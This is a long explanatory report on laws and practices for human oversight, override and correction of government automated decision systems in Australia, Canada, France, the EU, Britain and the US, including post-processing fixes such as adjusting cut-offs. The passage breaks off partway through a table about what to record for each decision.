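Many governments respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring a person to oversee them, as EU law does for some systems. The American scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and argued that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting a model's errors. He also argued that the policies can make things worse, because oversight that does not work gives a false sense of security and leads governments to adopt flawed systems they might otherwise have rejected. Vendors and agencies can then blame the official who was supposed to be in charge.

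The Home Office defends IPIC by saying that it is not an automated decision-making tool because it only makes recommendations, which staff consider. The software would still only make recommendations if staff accepted every one without reading the file, so their review is a safeguard only if they reject the bad ones.

Allegheny is the best evidence against Green's first claim, at least in its broadest form, because trained staff with good information caught some of the model's errors in real cases. *How Context Matters* also suggests that the failures are not inevitable, since an agency can change workloads, management and software more easily than human psychology. Another reply is that removing the official would be worse. Australian assessors have to let a result stand even when they can see that it is wrong.

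Green proposes public review before an agency adopts a system, rather than full automation. The agency would have to submit its justification for using an algorithm at all and its evidence that its particular form of oversight works. Allegheny's experience fits that proposal quite well, because it shows that oversight can work under certain conditions, which gives an agency without those conditions no reason to assume that its own oversight will work.

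An agency could gather this evidence inexpensively by adding some closed cases with known errors to a training exercise, giving staff their usual amount of time, and counting how many errors they catch. Staff might behave differently when no real family is involved, so the agency should also recalculate past results whenever it discovers a fault, as the Allegheny researchers did. It would have to measure errors caught, not just whether people like the arrangement. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025), for example, tests how different combinations of decision-makers affect people's sense of fairness, but a procedure can seem fair to applicants even if the official never notices a mistake.

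Overrides can even help a fault persist. Allegheny's screeners compensated for many of the wrong scores, but they do not seem to have noticed that the database was returning zeros. Each saw only a score that did not fit the family. Someone at the county would have had to look at many overrides together to see that the same inputs were repeatedly wrong.

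## Legal powers to replace an automated decision

Officials use an override before a model's result becomes an official decision. After that, replacing the decision requires a legal power. Some laws give this power to a minister or official, and others let the person affected demand a human review. A court can also set the decision aside, although the agency may then run the case through the same model again.

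### Australia's substitution powers

Australian law has allowed computers to make welfare decisions since 2001. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act lets the Secretary, who heads the department, arrange for computer programs to make decisions "under the Secretary's control" (section quoted in full in Jobberns and Guihot, 2024, *Digital Governance and Neoliberalism*). Each result "is taken to be a decision made by the Secretary", a provision lawyers call a deeming clause. This clause gives claimants a decision they can challenge and an official who answers for it, even if no official has seen the case.

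Jobberns and Guihot found 35 federal laws that let computers make decisions, most of them passed with little or no debate on that point. *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), by the Attorney-General's Department, counted 46. According to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which advises agencies on drafting laws, a system needs express authority from the legislature to make an administrative decision. The law must also name, by position or title, the person who is ultimately responsible.

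A deeming clause treats an official as having made the automated decision, but the official can change the result only with a substitution power or some other power to review the decision. Section 6A contains no substitution power. This does little harm in social security cases because the Secretary can review those decisions under a different section.

The Migration Act has a deeming clause and a substitution power. Section 495A lets the minister use computer programs to make any decision the minister may make under designated parts of migration law, according to an explanatory statement on the Federal Register of Legislation (2018). Section 495B lets the minister replace a computer's decision if the program was not functioning correctly. The new decision must be more favourable to the applicant and one the minister could have made under the same provision as the original.

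Suppose a visa requires savings of A$30,000. An applicant has A$35,000, but the program drops the last digit, reads A$3,500 and refuses the visa. Under section 495B, the minister can replace the refusal with a grant. The minister cannot use the section for an applicant who has only A$29,000, because the program worked and the law did not allow a grant. It is less clear whether the minister can use it if the programmers misread the law and set the minimum at A$40,000. The program is then doing what they intended, so a cautious official might conclude that it is functioning correctly.

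The minister also cannot use section 495B to take back a visa that the computer wrongly granted, and would need a separate power to cancel it. This limit matters because computers grant visas. Australia's Department of Home Affairs told The Koala News, for its article *Home Affairs confirms computer assisted processing used in student visa system*, that it had used computer-assisted processes for more than 20 years, including for decisions to grant student visas.

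Other Australian laws allow replacement on broader grounds. Under the Veterans' Entitlements Act, the commission responsible for veterans' benefits can replace a computer's decision if it is satisfied that the decision is incorrect. That power would cover the A$40,000 mistake, but it would probably not have helped Margaret Doyle, the aged care applicant whose assessor thinks she needs level 5. If the prescribed criteria put Doyle at level 4, that level is legally correct, even if it suits her poorly. The Ombudsman therefore recommended a power that applies when a result is clinically inappropriate.

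A power that the minister must use personally can help far fewer people. Section 351 of the Migration Act lets the minister replace a tribunal's decision with a more favourable one, as Hearsay's *When Ministerial Decisions Must Be Made Personally* explains. The minister has no duty even to consider a request. Because there were so many requests, a minister instructed officials to pass on only those with unique or exceptional circumstances. In 2023 the High Court of Australia held in *Davis v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* that these instructions went too far, because officials were in effect making a judgement that Parliament had reserved for the minister. The case involved decisions by officials rather than a computer, but a personal power to correct a model's results would also be limited by how many cases one minister could consider.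 If a faulty program refused 5,000 applications, the minister would have to consider each one or get Parliament to change the law.

Drafters also have to decide how a substitution power fits with appeals. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel asks agencies to consider whether the substituted decision is open to merits review. Unless the law provides for this, an applicant who appeals against a computer's refusal may have to start again, or have no appeal, if an official replaces the refusal with a grant on worse terms than the applicant wanted.

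The phrase "under the Secretary's control" might not cover the hosted models that agencies are moving to. A department clearly controls a program that its own staff wrote and run, but this is harder to argue when a vendor can replace the model without the department's agreement. If a court decided that a program was outside the Secretary's control, the deeming clause would not apply, and the department might have thousands of results with no clear legal status.

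### The Robodebt recommendations

Australia's rule-based Robodebt scheme claimed welfare debts from hundreds of thousands of people. It averaged a person's annual income over the year's fortnights and treated any difference from the fortnightly income they had reported as a sign of overpayment. This produced false debts for people with irregular work. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including when they were unemployed and entitled to benefits.

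The royal commission into the scheme reported in July 2023. In Recommendation 17.1, it asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation. The commission said that people affected by automated decisions should have a clear path to review, departments should explain in plain language how they use automation, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. In Recommendation 17.2, it asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

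Neither recommendation expressly calls for a substitution power. A "clear path" to review might lead to an official who can only check that the data is right. The Attorney-General's Department raised such a power in its consultation paper, as a way to correct errors in addition to merits review. It also discussed letting a system make only favourable decisions and sending possible refusals to a human, but warned that this could add cost and delay without helping anyone if the official had no discretion to reach a different result. That concern holds only when the program applies the law correctly, because an official without discretion can still correct a the program's legal error by applying the law properly.

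Progress has been slow. Brookes's *Robodebt ruins* reported that the government set aside more than A$10 million for the framework and for reviving a council that oversees administrative law. The public consultation closed on 15 January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In July 2026 the government again put the Attorney-General in charge of work on a framework, this time as one of five AI safety priorities listed in iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

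On 7 September 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill to carry out both recommendations. It would require human oversight and an override for high-risk decisions, and a fast right to review, according to Kate Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). The Ombudsman would also keep a public register of automated systems. Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) reports that at least 23 federal agencies make automated decisions and only four disclosed this on their websites. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reported Chaney's objection that the government's promised fix for aged care covered only "clearly incorrect" results.

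The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is preparing its own safeguards. A spokesperson for the Attorney-General said consultations were continuing.

From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in automated decisions that significantly affect people. According to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*, this duty can apply even if a person makes the final decision. Applicants may learn that a computer was involved, but the duty does not give officials the power to change the computer's result.

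### Canada's directive

Canada decides how much human involvement an automated system needs partly by how easily its effects can be reversed. The Treasury Board's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they use a system. The answers place the system at one of four levels. At level I, the effects of a decision are usually brief and reversible. At level III they are hard to reverse and ongoing, and at level IV they are irreversible and permanent.

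A system can decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV. Departments must also tell people how to challenge a decision.

This approach is attractive because a person is involved before any harm occurs. But the department fills in the questionnaire about its own system and may underestimate the effects. A two-month payment delay looks reversible on the form, but it might not be for Joan Pryce, the benefit claimant who could lose her flat over unpaid rent.

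The directive is also an administrative policy, not a statute. It can oblige a department to put a human in charge, but it cannot give that human a power the relevant Act withholds. If an Act makes anyone with savings over a certain amount ineligible, the official at level IV has to refuse them just as the computer would.

### France's rule on algorithms that change themselves

In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council upheld a law that let public authorities base individual decisions solely on an algorithm, but only because the law included safeguards. The authority must disclose that it used an algorithm and, on request, explain its main characteristics. If it cannot explain them without revealing a protected secret, it may not rely on the algorithm alone. Fully automated decisions may not use sensitive data, such as information about a person's health or religion.

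The person affected must also be able to ask the authority to reconsider, and the authority may not rely solely on the algorithm when it does so. This rule is one of the clearest safeguards against a review that only repeats the original calculation. If a town hall's software refuses someone a nursery place, the official who handles the complaint must do more than run the same facts through the software again.

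The Council also required the authority to have enough control over the algorithm and its development to explain, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied to a particular person. It concluded that an authority may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

Under this ruling, an agency could still use a learned model if it trained and tested the model and then kept its parameters fixed, because the model would not revise its own rules while in use. The agency would still have to explain how the model reached a result, which could be difficult with a large model. The ruling did not deal with hosted models that a vendor updates. In that case the vendor changes the rules, not the algorithm, but the Council's reasoning seems to apply, because an authority that learns of an update only after its results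 have changed can hardly claim to control how the algorithm develops.

The rule covers only decisions based *solely* on an algorithm, so an authority can avoid it by having an official approve each result. Whether that approval works as a check on the algorithm depends on the conditions that made some of Allegheny County's call screeners effective and gave Polish caseworkers little reason to disagree with it.

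### Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the EU the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing of personal data and have a legal or similarly significant effect, such as the loss of a benefit. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that EU or national law authorises.

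Governments mostly rely on the exception in Article 22 of the GDPR for automated decisions authorised by law. This exception only requires the authorising law to contain "suitable measures" to protect people. For decisions based on contract or consent, Article 22 itself guarantees the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A benefit claimant must therefore check national law to find out whether an official has to reconsider the case and what that official may change.

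Agencies and vendors could once easily avoid Article 22 by saying that the software only produced a score and a person made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA would not explain in detail how it had calculated the score, and argued that the bank made the decision.

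The Court held that calculating the credit score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. Otherwise nobody would be fully answerable, because the credit agency could say it had decided nothing and the bank would not know how the score worked.

The case involved two private companies, but the same argument could apply when a government buys risk scores from a vendor. If officials refuse nearly everyone with a low score, a court might treat the vendor's score as the decision even though an official signs the letter. Override rates could be evidence of how strongly the outcome depends on the scores.

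People also need to know enough about a result to contest it. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and the customer asked how the check worked. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. On 27 February 2025 the Court held that handing over a complex formula is not enough. The company that ran the check must explain, in terms the person can understand, which personal data it used and how it used them to reach the result. It might show how far different data would have led to a different result.

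Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy. The Court held that national law cannot rule out access in every case involving a trade secret. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides what the person may see, a procedure that Houston's teachers did not have.

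This kind of explanation could show Pryce that her award would have been £90 higher if the software had used her net earnings. She would still need an official or tribunal to raise the award.

### Britain's new rules

Britain kept a version of the GDPR when it left the EU. If a law authorised an automated decision, section 14 of the Data Protection Act 2018 required the organisation to tell the person about it in writing. The person then had a month to ask the organisation to reconsider or to make a new decision that was not based solely on automated processing.

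The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced these rules, and the new ones took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now automate significant decisions in most cases without relying on one of the old exceptions, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data. Public bodies and companies alike must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

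The Act also defines a decision based solely on automated processing as one with "no meaningful human involvement". The safeguards should therefore still apply when an official clicks "accept" without opening the file. But ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, which could weaken or strengthen the protection without a new Act.

"Human intervention" can get Pryce a different award if an official reads her payslips and the regulations and sees that the law counts net earnings. The official will confirm the mistake, however, by only checking that the clerk entered the figures correctly and then running the same software. The old right to a new decision "not based solely on automated processing" was a little more explicit about what the human had to do.

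### The EU AI Act's oversight duty

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the company that provides a high-risk AI system to design it so that the people overseeing it can decide not to use it in a particular situation, or can disregard, override or reverse its output. Those people must also be able to understand the system's limits and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The agency that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

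High-risk uses include deciding whether someone qualifies for essential public benefits and helping officials examine asylum and visa applications. The duties were due to apply to these uses from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to comply for systems already in use, unless the design changed significantly.

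Two gaps will remain after those dates. First, the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people, so it would not cover many of the simple benefit calculators that have caused trouble. Second, officials may be able to reject an output in the software without having the legal power to decide differently, as Australia's aged care assessors found. A European agency could meet the Act's design requirement and still have no lawful alternative to the output if the agency's own law prescribes the result.

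### Whether there is a decision to challenge

If no official helps, the person affected can go to court. *Robogovt* (Ng, 2025) compares how people have challenged automated decisions in Australia, Britain and the United States. Challenges to a system's data and code under discrimination law have mostly failed because discrimination is hard to prove in these cases. Challenges to the results have succeeded in all three countries on the ground that the decision was irrational or the procedure unfair.

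A court may first have to settle whether there is a decision at all. In 2014 an official in the Australian Taxation Office entered details into a computer template, which generated a letter to a taxpayer named Pintarich. The letter offered to accept A$839,115.43, including an estimated interest charge, if Pintarich paid by the end of January. Pintarich borrowed money and paid. The tax office later demanded more interest, saying that the letter was a mistake and that nobody had decided to waive the rest.

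In 2018 a three-judge court ruled two to one for the tax office. The majority held that a decision ordinarily requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and some outward expression of it. The letter expressed a conclusion that the official had never reached, so it was not a decision and did not bind the tax office.

The dissenting judge, Duncan Kerr, thought the law should not require a human mental process when agencies increasingly automate their work. Kerr worried that an official could issue a letter that any reader would take for a decision, and the agency could later disown it. The majority's rule protects the public from accidental giveaways. But it also lets an agency escape a computer's mistake without using any power to withdraw a decision, so the agency doesn't have to meet the conditions that usually protect people who have relied on one.

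The rule can also hurt someone who is refused. If the letter is not a decision, the person may have nothing to appeal against and has to ask the agency to decide properly. A deeming clause would probably have changed the outcome in Pintarich's case, because the law would have treated the computer's result as an official's decision whether or not anyone had thought about it. Sales expects British courts to have to decide whether a system's result is a "decision" under the relevant statute.

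### The Tennessee ruling

Suing a government does not give the court direct control over the government's contractor. In 2020, people who had lost Medicaid coverage sued Tennessee, whose eligibility system Deloitte had built. In August 2024, federal judge Waverly Crenshaw ruled that the state had broken Medicaid law and violated the constitutional right to due process. The state had ended people's coverage without properly considering every category under which they might qualify, and had denied some of them fair hearings. The judge wrote that people should not need "luck, perseverance, and zealous lawyering" to get benefits they were entitled to.

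Deloitte was not a defendant, which mainly affects the remedy. A US federal court can order the losing party to do something, and the order also binds the party's agents and anyone who knowingly helps it disobey. A judge could therefore order Tennessee to consider every category before it ends anyone's coverage. If this requires new code, the state must have Deloitte write it under their contract, which can involve estimates and delays.

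Plaintiffs could ask for an order that the state can follow without the contractor, such as one forbidding it to end anyone's coverage until a caseworker has checked the other categories. These checks would be slow and expensive, but they would protect people while the contractor worked on the software and give the state a strong reason to hurry. An order that only requires the state to repair the system leaves people without coverage until the repair is finished.

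### Access to source code

A court cannot easily correct a fault that nobody has been able to find. The Spanish government uses a rule-based program called BOSCO to decide who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for government transparency, found that the program was refusing people who appeared to be entitled to it. In 2018, Civio asked for the source code. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and lower courts agreed.

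On 11 September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ruled that Civio was entitled to the code. It treated access to the code as part of the public's right to know how the government makes decisions, and held that intellectual property and security did not justify a complete refusal. The state owned the program, which weakened the argument for secrecy. A vendor selling the code to many customers would have a stronger commercial objection.

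Reading the code of a rule-based program can be enough to identify the mistake. If the law covers any pensioner below a certain income but the program checks for only one kind of pension, a programmer can point to the missing condition. The code of a learned model would reveal much less without its weights and, in many cases, its training data. Even with BOSCO, the ruling gave Civio the right to see the code but no right to change it or reopen anyone's refusal.

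Code does not always have to be published for a lawsuit to proceed. Sales suggested that British judges could let a claimant's experts examine commercially sensitive code within a confidentiality ring, a small group of people who promise not to disclose it. Courts already do this in intellectual property and competition cases. Judges might also need to hear experts questioned in person, which Sales expects to be expensive and slow. A claimant disputing £90 could not pay for this, so these cases will probably depend on campaign groups or on many claimants suing together.

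Sales also asked whether a claimant has to prove that a whole system is flawed. Pryce could win by showing that the software used the wrong earnings figure for her. If the court required evidence about everyone else's awards, she would need data that only the department has.

### Sending a case back to the same model

Suppose Pryce wins and the court quashes her award. Nothing replaces it until the department decides again. If staff enter the same payslips into the same software, it will again use her gross earnings and produce the same award. The department would still have complied with the court's order if the order only quashed the old decision.

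Some review procedures send a disputed decision back to the automated system that made it. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) complained of Australian reviews, including at the Administrative Review Tribunal, in which the reviewer can only order another assessment by the same system.

A court or tribunal can avoid the problem by choosing a different order:

| Order | What the department must do for Pryce | Could the software repeat the mistake? |
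|---|---|---|
| Quash the decision | Decide again | Yes |
| Quash it and direct a new decision based on net earnings | Decide again using the right figure | Not lawfully, even if staff have to calculate by hand |
| Substitute the correct award | Pay the amount the tribunal has set | Not for this decision, though it might for a later one |
| Forbid the use of the software for these awards | Use another method for everyone | No, until the department corrects the software |

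In England, a court that quashes a decision can send it back with a direction to decide in line with the court's findings, so those findings limit what the department can do next. If the judge finds only that the department gave inadequate reasons, the department can run the same model again and explain the result better. But if the judge finds that the law requires the department to use net earnings, the department cannot lawfully repeat the old result.

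Better reasons can be a problem if staff work them out after seeing the model's answer. Sales thinks courts should be somewhat more open to later explanations of automated decisions than of human ones, since a fast system may not give reasons on the spot. But judges should look at these explanations carefully, especially when the responsible official cannot explain why the system reached its result. With a learned model, a court could go further and direct that someone who has not seen the score decide from the file, since an official who has seen it may simply find reasons to agree with it.

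English courts rarely make the new decision themselves. When the High Court quashes a decision, it can substitute its own only if the original came from a court or tribunal that made a legal error, and only one outcome was possible without that error. It therefore cannot replace a department's decision with its own, even if the right answer is simple arithmetic. Pryce is better off appealing to a tribunal, which can set the correct award. German administrative courts have a broader power. If the facts are complete and the law allows only one result, the court orders the authority to issue that decision. If the authority still has a choice, the court orders it to decide again, following the court's view of the law.

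A court order against using the model also protects people who have not sued. The judge in the Houston teachers' case favoured this approach. A settlement can have a similar effect. Michigan had used an automated system called MiDAS to accuse more than 40,000 people of unemployment benefit fraud, most of them wrongly. In a 2017 settlement, the state's unemployment agency agreed not to use the system's automated functions without human review, as Ng describes. It also agreed to reverse certain fraud findings and issue refunds.

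Judges may hesitate to stop a system on which thousands of payments depend. Since 2022 English courts have been able to delay a quashing order or limit its effect on past decisions. A judge could give the department three months to correct the earnings rule before the order takes effect. Payments would continue, but unless the judge attached conditions, Pryce and everyone else in her position would be underpaid for another three months.

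None of these orders would get Doyle a higher level of home support if the aged care rules clearly put her at level 4. A tribunal has to apply the same rules as the delegate, and a court that ordered the delegate to decide lawfully would in effect be ordering level 4. She would have to show that the assessor recorded something wrongly, that the delegate misread the rules, or that the rules went beyond what the Act allows. If a court struck down the rules, the government would need new ones before it could give anyone a level under them.

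## Correcting results without altering the model

The aged care rules bind Doyle's delegate to the tool's result. Where the law gives officials more discretion, a ministry can add its own step between the model's result and the legal decision. It can move the cut-off, adjust one group's scores, block certain results, send some cases to an official, or ignore the model for some cases. It doesn't need the vendor's code or weights to do any of this. These steps are also more dependable than the manual workarounds in Texas, because the ministry applies them to every case that meets a written condition.

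### Moving the cut-off

Nevada gives schools extra money for pupils at risk of not graduating on time. *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the state identifies these pupils with a machine learning model from the software company Infinite Campus, which turns about 70 facts about each pupil into a "GRAD score". Pupils with scores in the lowest fifth qualify. The Nevada Independent reported in *Nevada's new education funding formula 'a huge stride' but funding needs persist* that the cut-off was 72, on a scale from 50 to 150, and that schools could not tell how much each fact affected the score.

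Nevada could help more pupils by raising the cut-off, which would require only their scores and the legal authority to change it, not access to the secret formula. The vendor promoted this flexibility in a video, according to Educate Nevada Now (2024), an advocacy group that opposes the scheme. But a state statute defines at-risk pupils as a "quintile", or fifth. In March 2024 the state's school funding commission voted in favour of letting the State Board of Education set the number instead. More than two years later, the commission's *Bill Draft Request* (2026) still listed this only as a possible topic for a bill.

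A new cut-off can correct a model that is too strict or too generous with everyone, but it does not change the order in which the model ranks people. Some Nevada principals did not know which facts the model used, so their schools may not have entered them all. If missing attendance records give a struggling pupil a score of 100, raising the cut-off from 72 to 80 will help other pupils but not that one.

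Nevada's cut-off also fixes the share of pupils who qualify, however many need help, so a pupil can lose the funding because other pupils' scores have fallen. Between the 2022–23 and 2023–24 school years, 27% of the pupils who qualified lost their eligibility because of score changes, and a slightly larger number became eligible for the same reason. Many pupils' circumstances had presumably changed, so this turnover doesn't show how many scores were wrong.

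### Adding points for one group

Suppose a ministry buys a model that scores applicants for a training grant, and refuses anyone who scores below 40. Officials reassess a sample of applicants by hand and find that the model scores seasonal workers 10 points too low on average, because it treats the off-season as unemployment. Two seasonal workers, Marsh and Reyes, both score 35. Marsh has five months off each year and Reyes has one, so the fault lowers Marsh's score far more. The ministry adds 10 points to every seasonal worker's score.

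| | Marsh | Reyes |
|---|---|---|
| Model's score | 35 (refused) | 35 (refused) |
| Correct score | 52 (should be accepted) | 38 (should be refused) |
| Model's error | −17 | −3 |
| Score after adding 10 | 45 (accepted) | 45 (accepted) |
| Remaining error | −7 | +7 |

The average error has gone from −10 to zero. Marsh now rightly gets the grant, but Reyes gets one wrongly, so one of the two decisions is still wrong. The ministry may prefer this mistake if refusing a qualified person does more harm than paying an unqualified one.

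Lowering the cut-off to 30 for seasonal workers would have the same effect. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) describes this equivalence in general terms. These two applicants have the same score and belong to the same group, so any rule that uses only those two facts must treat them alike. To separate them, the ministry would have to use another fact, such as the number of months each had off.

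A group correction requires the model's scores, a reliable estimate of the error and a record of who belongs to the group. It can reduce a known average error, but it can also move mistakes from one person to another. Oregon's child welfare agency, Oregon DHS, measured this in 2019. Its machine-learning model estimated whether a child named in a report of abuse or neglect would later be removed from home. The agency had built the model itself, but corrected the results afterwards by setting different cut-offs for different racial and ethnic groups.

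On past cases, the correction lowered the model's accuracy only from 81% to 79% and made error rates much more similar between groups. Among Native American children who were not removed, the share wrongly rated as high risk fell from 34% to 27%. But the correction increased false alarms for some groups. Among Black children who were not removed, that share rose from 15% to 21%, although the model also missed fewer of the Black children who were later removed (29% instead of 36%).

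Oregon stopped using the tool in 2022, according to Willamette Week's *Oregon Department of Human Services Ends Its Use of Child Abuse Risk* (2022). A spokesperson said the move was unrelated to recent media coverage of algorithmic bias, so the decision is not evidence that the correction failed.

### Blocking a result

A blocking rule stops a result that the ministry knows must be wrong. If the law guarantees a training grant to anyone made redundant in the past year, the ministry can check whether an applicant has a redundancy notice before it sends any refusal. Michigan's Medicaid system makes a similar check before it approves Plan First, though Deloitte had to build that check into the software.

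The ministry can apply the rule without knowing why the model went wrong, but it must receive the result before the applicant does and have the facts that the rule depends on. The rule misses applicants whose redundancy notice is not on file, and it cannot settle cases that require judgement. The ministry must also decide what happens to a blocked case. If the law settles the answer, the software can approve the grant. Otherwise, an official has to decide.

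### Sending cases to an official

The ministry could instead have an official review every seasonal worker who scores between 20 and 50. From their work histories, the official could see that the fault lowered Marsh's score far more than Reyes's, and accept only Marsh. This is the best of the five methods for errors that vary from person to person. It requires staff who have access to the files, enough time and the legal power to override the score.

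The range of scores that officials review should be wide enough to cover the largest likely errors. A range starting at 30 would cover an error of 10 points but miss an applicant who scores 25 and should have scored 42. A wider range catches more errors but gives each official more files to read. The review achieves little if officials accept the score anyway, as Polish caseworkers usually did.

### Ignoring the model for some cases

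An agency can also exclude a class of cases from the tool. According to the ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, Allegheny County does not use its screening tool to decide whether to investigate allegations of abuse or severe neglect, because it must investigate all of them. Oregon's tool did not score reports about children already in foster care, about 4% of incoming reports, because the agency handled them under a different procedure.

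These agencies excluded the cases for legal or procedural reasons, but a ministry could do the same with a group for which the model works badly, provided it can recognise the cases in advance. This removes all the model's errors for that group, including ones nobody has understood. However, the cases must then be decided another way, and officials who decide them by hand may be slow and inconsistent. People just outside the excluded group also still get the faulty result.

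### Six corrections tested on Ontario students

Colleges use early-warning systems to predict which students will not finish their programmes, so that advisers can contact them. Many colleges buy these systems and cannot change the model. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested six ways of making the predictions fairer without changing the model.

The researchers used 168,550 records of students entering their first semester at a public college in Ontario, Canada, to predict whether each student would complete the programme in the time allowed. They could not experiment on the college's own system, so they trained a similar model on the college's data and treated it as if a vendor controlled it. They measured the effects on 42,138 records kept out of training.

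Before any of the six corrections, the model predicted success for 91.6% of international students and 75.6% of domestic students. It wrongly predicted success for 56.3% of the international students who later failed or left, and for 43.8% of the domestic students who did. Advisers would never have contacted these students, who are labelled "missed" in the table.

| Correction | What it does | Measured effect |
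|---|---|---|
| GetFair | Tunes a single cut-off for everyone | Narrowed the gap in predicted success between domestic and international students from 16 to 12 points, but missed 49.9% of struggling domestic students |
| Decoupled classifiers | Recalibrates scores separately for each group | Changed 23 predictions when correcting for age, and none for gender or residency |
| Reject option | Changes results near the cut-off in favour of one group | Widened the domestic–international gap from 16 to 21 points |
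| Modification with bias scores | Reverses results that a separate calculation marks as biased | Raised the share of struggling women missed from 56.1% to 83.7%, and of men from 40.6% to 73.4% |
| Bias mitigation | Estimates how a result would differ if the student belonged to another group | Raised the share of struggling international students missed from 56.3% to 77.3% |
| Group-balanced conformal prediction | Sets each group's cut-off so that about half are predicted to succeed | Flagged about half of all students as at risk |

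Modification with bias scores can improve a fairness measure while making the service worse. It was meant to recognise successful women and successful men equally often, and it cut the difference from 3.5 percentage points to 0.3, largely by predicting success for more students, including thousands who did not succeed. A college that monitored only that difference would see an improvement, even though its advisers would be told about far fewer students in trouble.

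The reject option and bias mitigation methods both helped the wrong group because the researchers adapted them on the assumption that the smallest group was disadvantaged. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for more of them. When the researchers instead favoured the group with the lowest predicted success, the reject option narrowed the gap to 8.6 points, though it missed more struggling domestic students, and bias mitigation changed nothing. The failures were therefore partly due to how the researchers adapted the methods, but a college could easily make the same assumption.

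Flagging half of all students would overwhelm most colleges. With 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have about 100 to contact in the first weeks of term. But the researchers chose the 50% target, and the uncorrected model flagged fewer than one student in five. A more realistic target would have led to far fewer students being flagged, so this result doesn't rule out separate cut-offs for each group. Oregon, for example, kept its new cut-offs close to the old ones.

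None of the methods reliably helped very small groups. The test data had only 42 students whose gender was recorded as unknown, too few to estimate a correction well. Only 47% of students had a record of whether they were the first in their family to attend college, so the researchers could not properly examine first-generation students.

McConvey and colleagues concluded that no method delivered consistent gains. They use "fairness theatre" for corrections that improve dashboard figures while the errors affecting students persist or get worse. Their exact percentages come from one college and a substitute model, so they would not apply to a vendor's system. But an agency using such a system probably still risks correcting in the wrong direction if it does not check which group is worse off.

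### Legal risks of group corrections and unpublished rules

Treating groups differently can be unlawful even when it makes results more accurate. In the 1980s, a US government system for referring job applicants to employers converted their test scores into percentiles within three groups: Black, Hispanic and other. The aim was to stop the test from harming minority applicants' chances, according to the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*. The Departments of Labor and Justice disagreed about whether this was legal.

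In 1991, Congress banned employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, because of "race, color, religion, sex, or national origin" (U.S. Code, *Title 42*, 2011). An American public employer whose test scored Black applicants 10 points too low probably could not add 10 points to their scores, and would have to change or drop the test. Correcting for seasonal work is less risky because it addresses the cause of the error and does not depend on a characteristic such as race.

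In Europe, a ministry may also have trouble getting the data. Article 4a of the EU AI Act, which the Digital Omnibus added in July 2026, lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally and only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. The provider is usually the vendor, so a ministry that only uses the system cannot assume that this permission covers it. The permission also does not settle whether extra points for one group are lawful, because it concerns only the use of data.

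One well-known correction method randomly selects whose results to reverse, as *Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness* (2018) notes. An official would struggle to explain to a refused applicant why someone with the same score and circumstances was accepted.

Secret corrections create a similar problem. If the ministry tells Reyes only that the final score was 45, Reyes cannot know that the model's score was 35 or question the 10-point correction. Staff can also invent unpublished rules. Oregon DHS worried that a worker who saw scores from 1 to 100 might act on scores above 40 for girls but only above 50 for boys, so it showed staff just four risk levels. Publishing a correction may tempt people to claim falsely that they do seasonal work, but the ministry can ask for proof.

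Once the EU AI Act's high-risk duties apply, public bodies will have to plan for some of these problems before they first use a system. They will have to assess which groups it may harm and what they will do if that happens, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They will also have to send the assessment's results to a regulator, but applicants may still not learn of a correction unless the agency publishes it.

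### What to record about each decision

A ministry can only apply, check and withdraw these corrections if it records how it reached each decision. Reyes's record might look like this:

| Item | Reyes's record | Why the ministry needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | One month without work each year | To check the facts and score the case again |
| Model version | 3.2 | To find out whether an update changed the results |
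| Raw score | 35 | To measure the model's own error |
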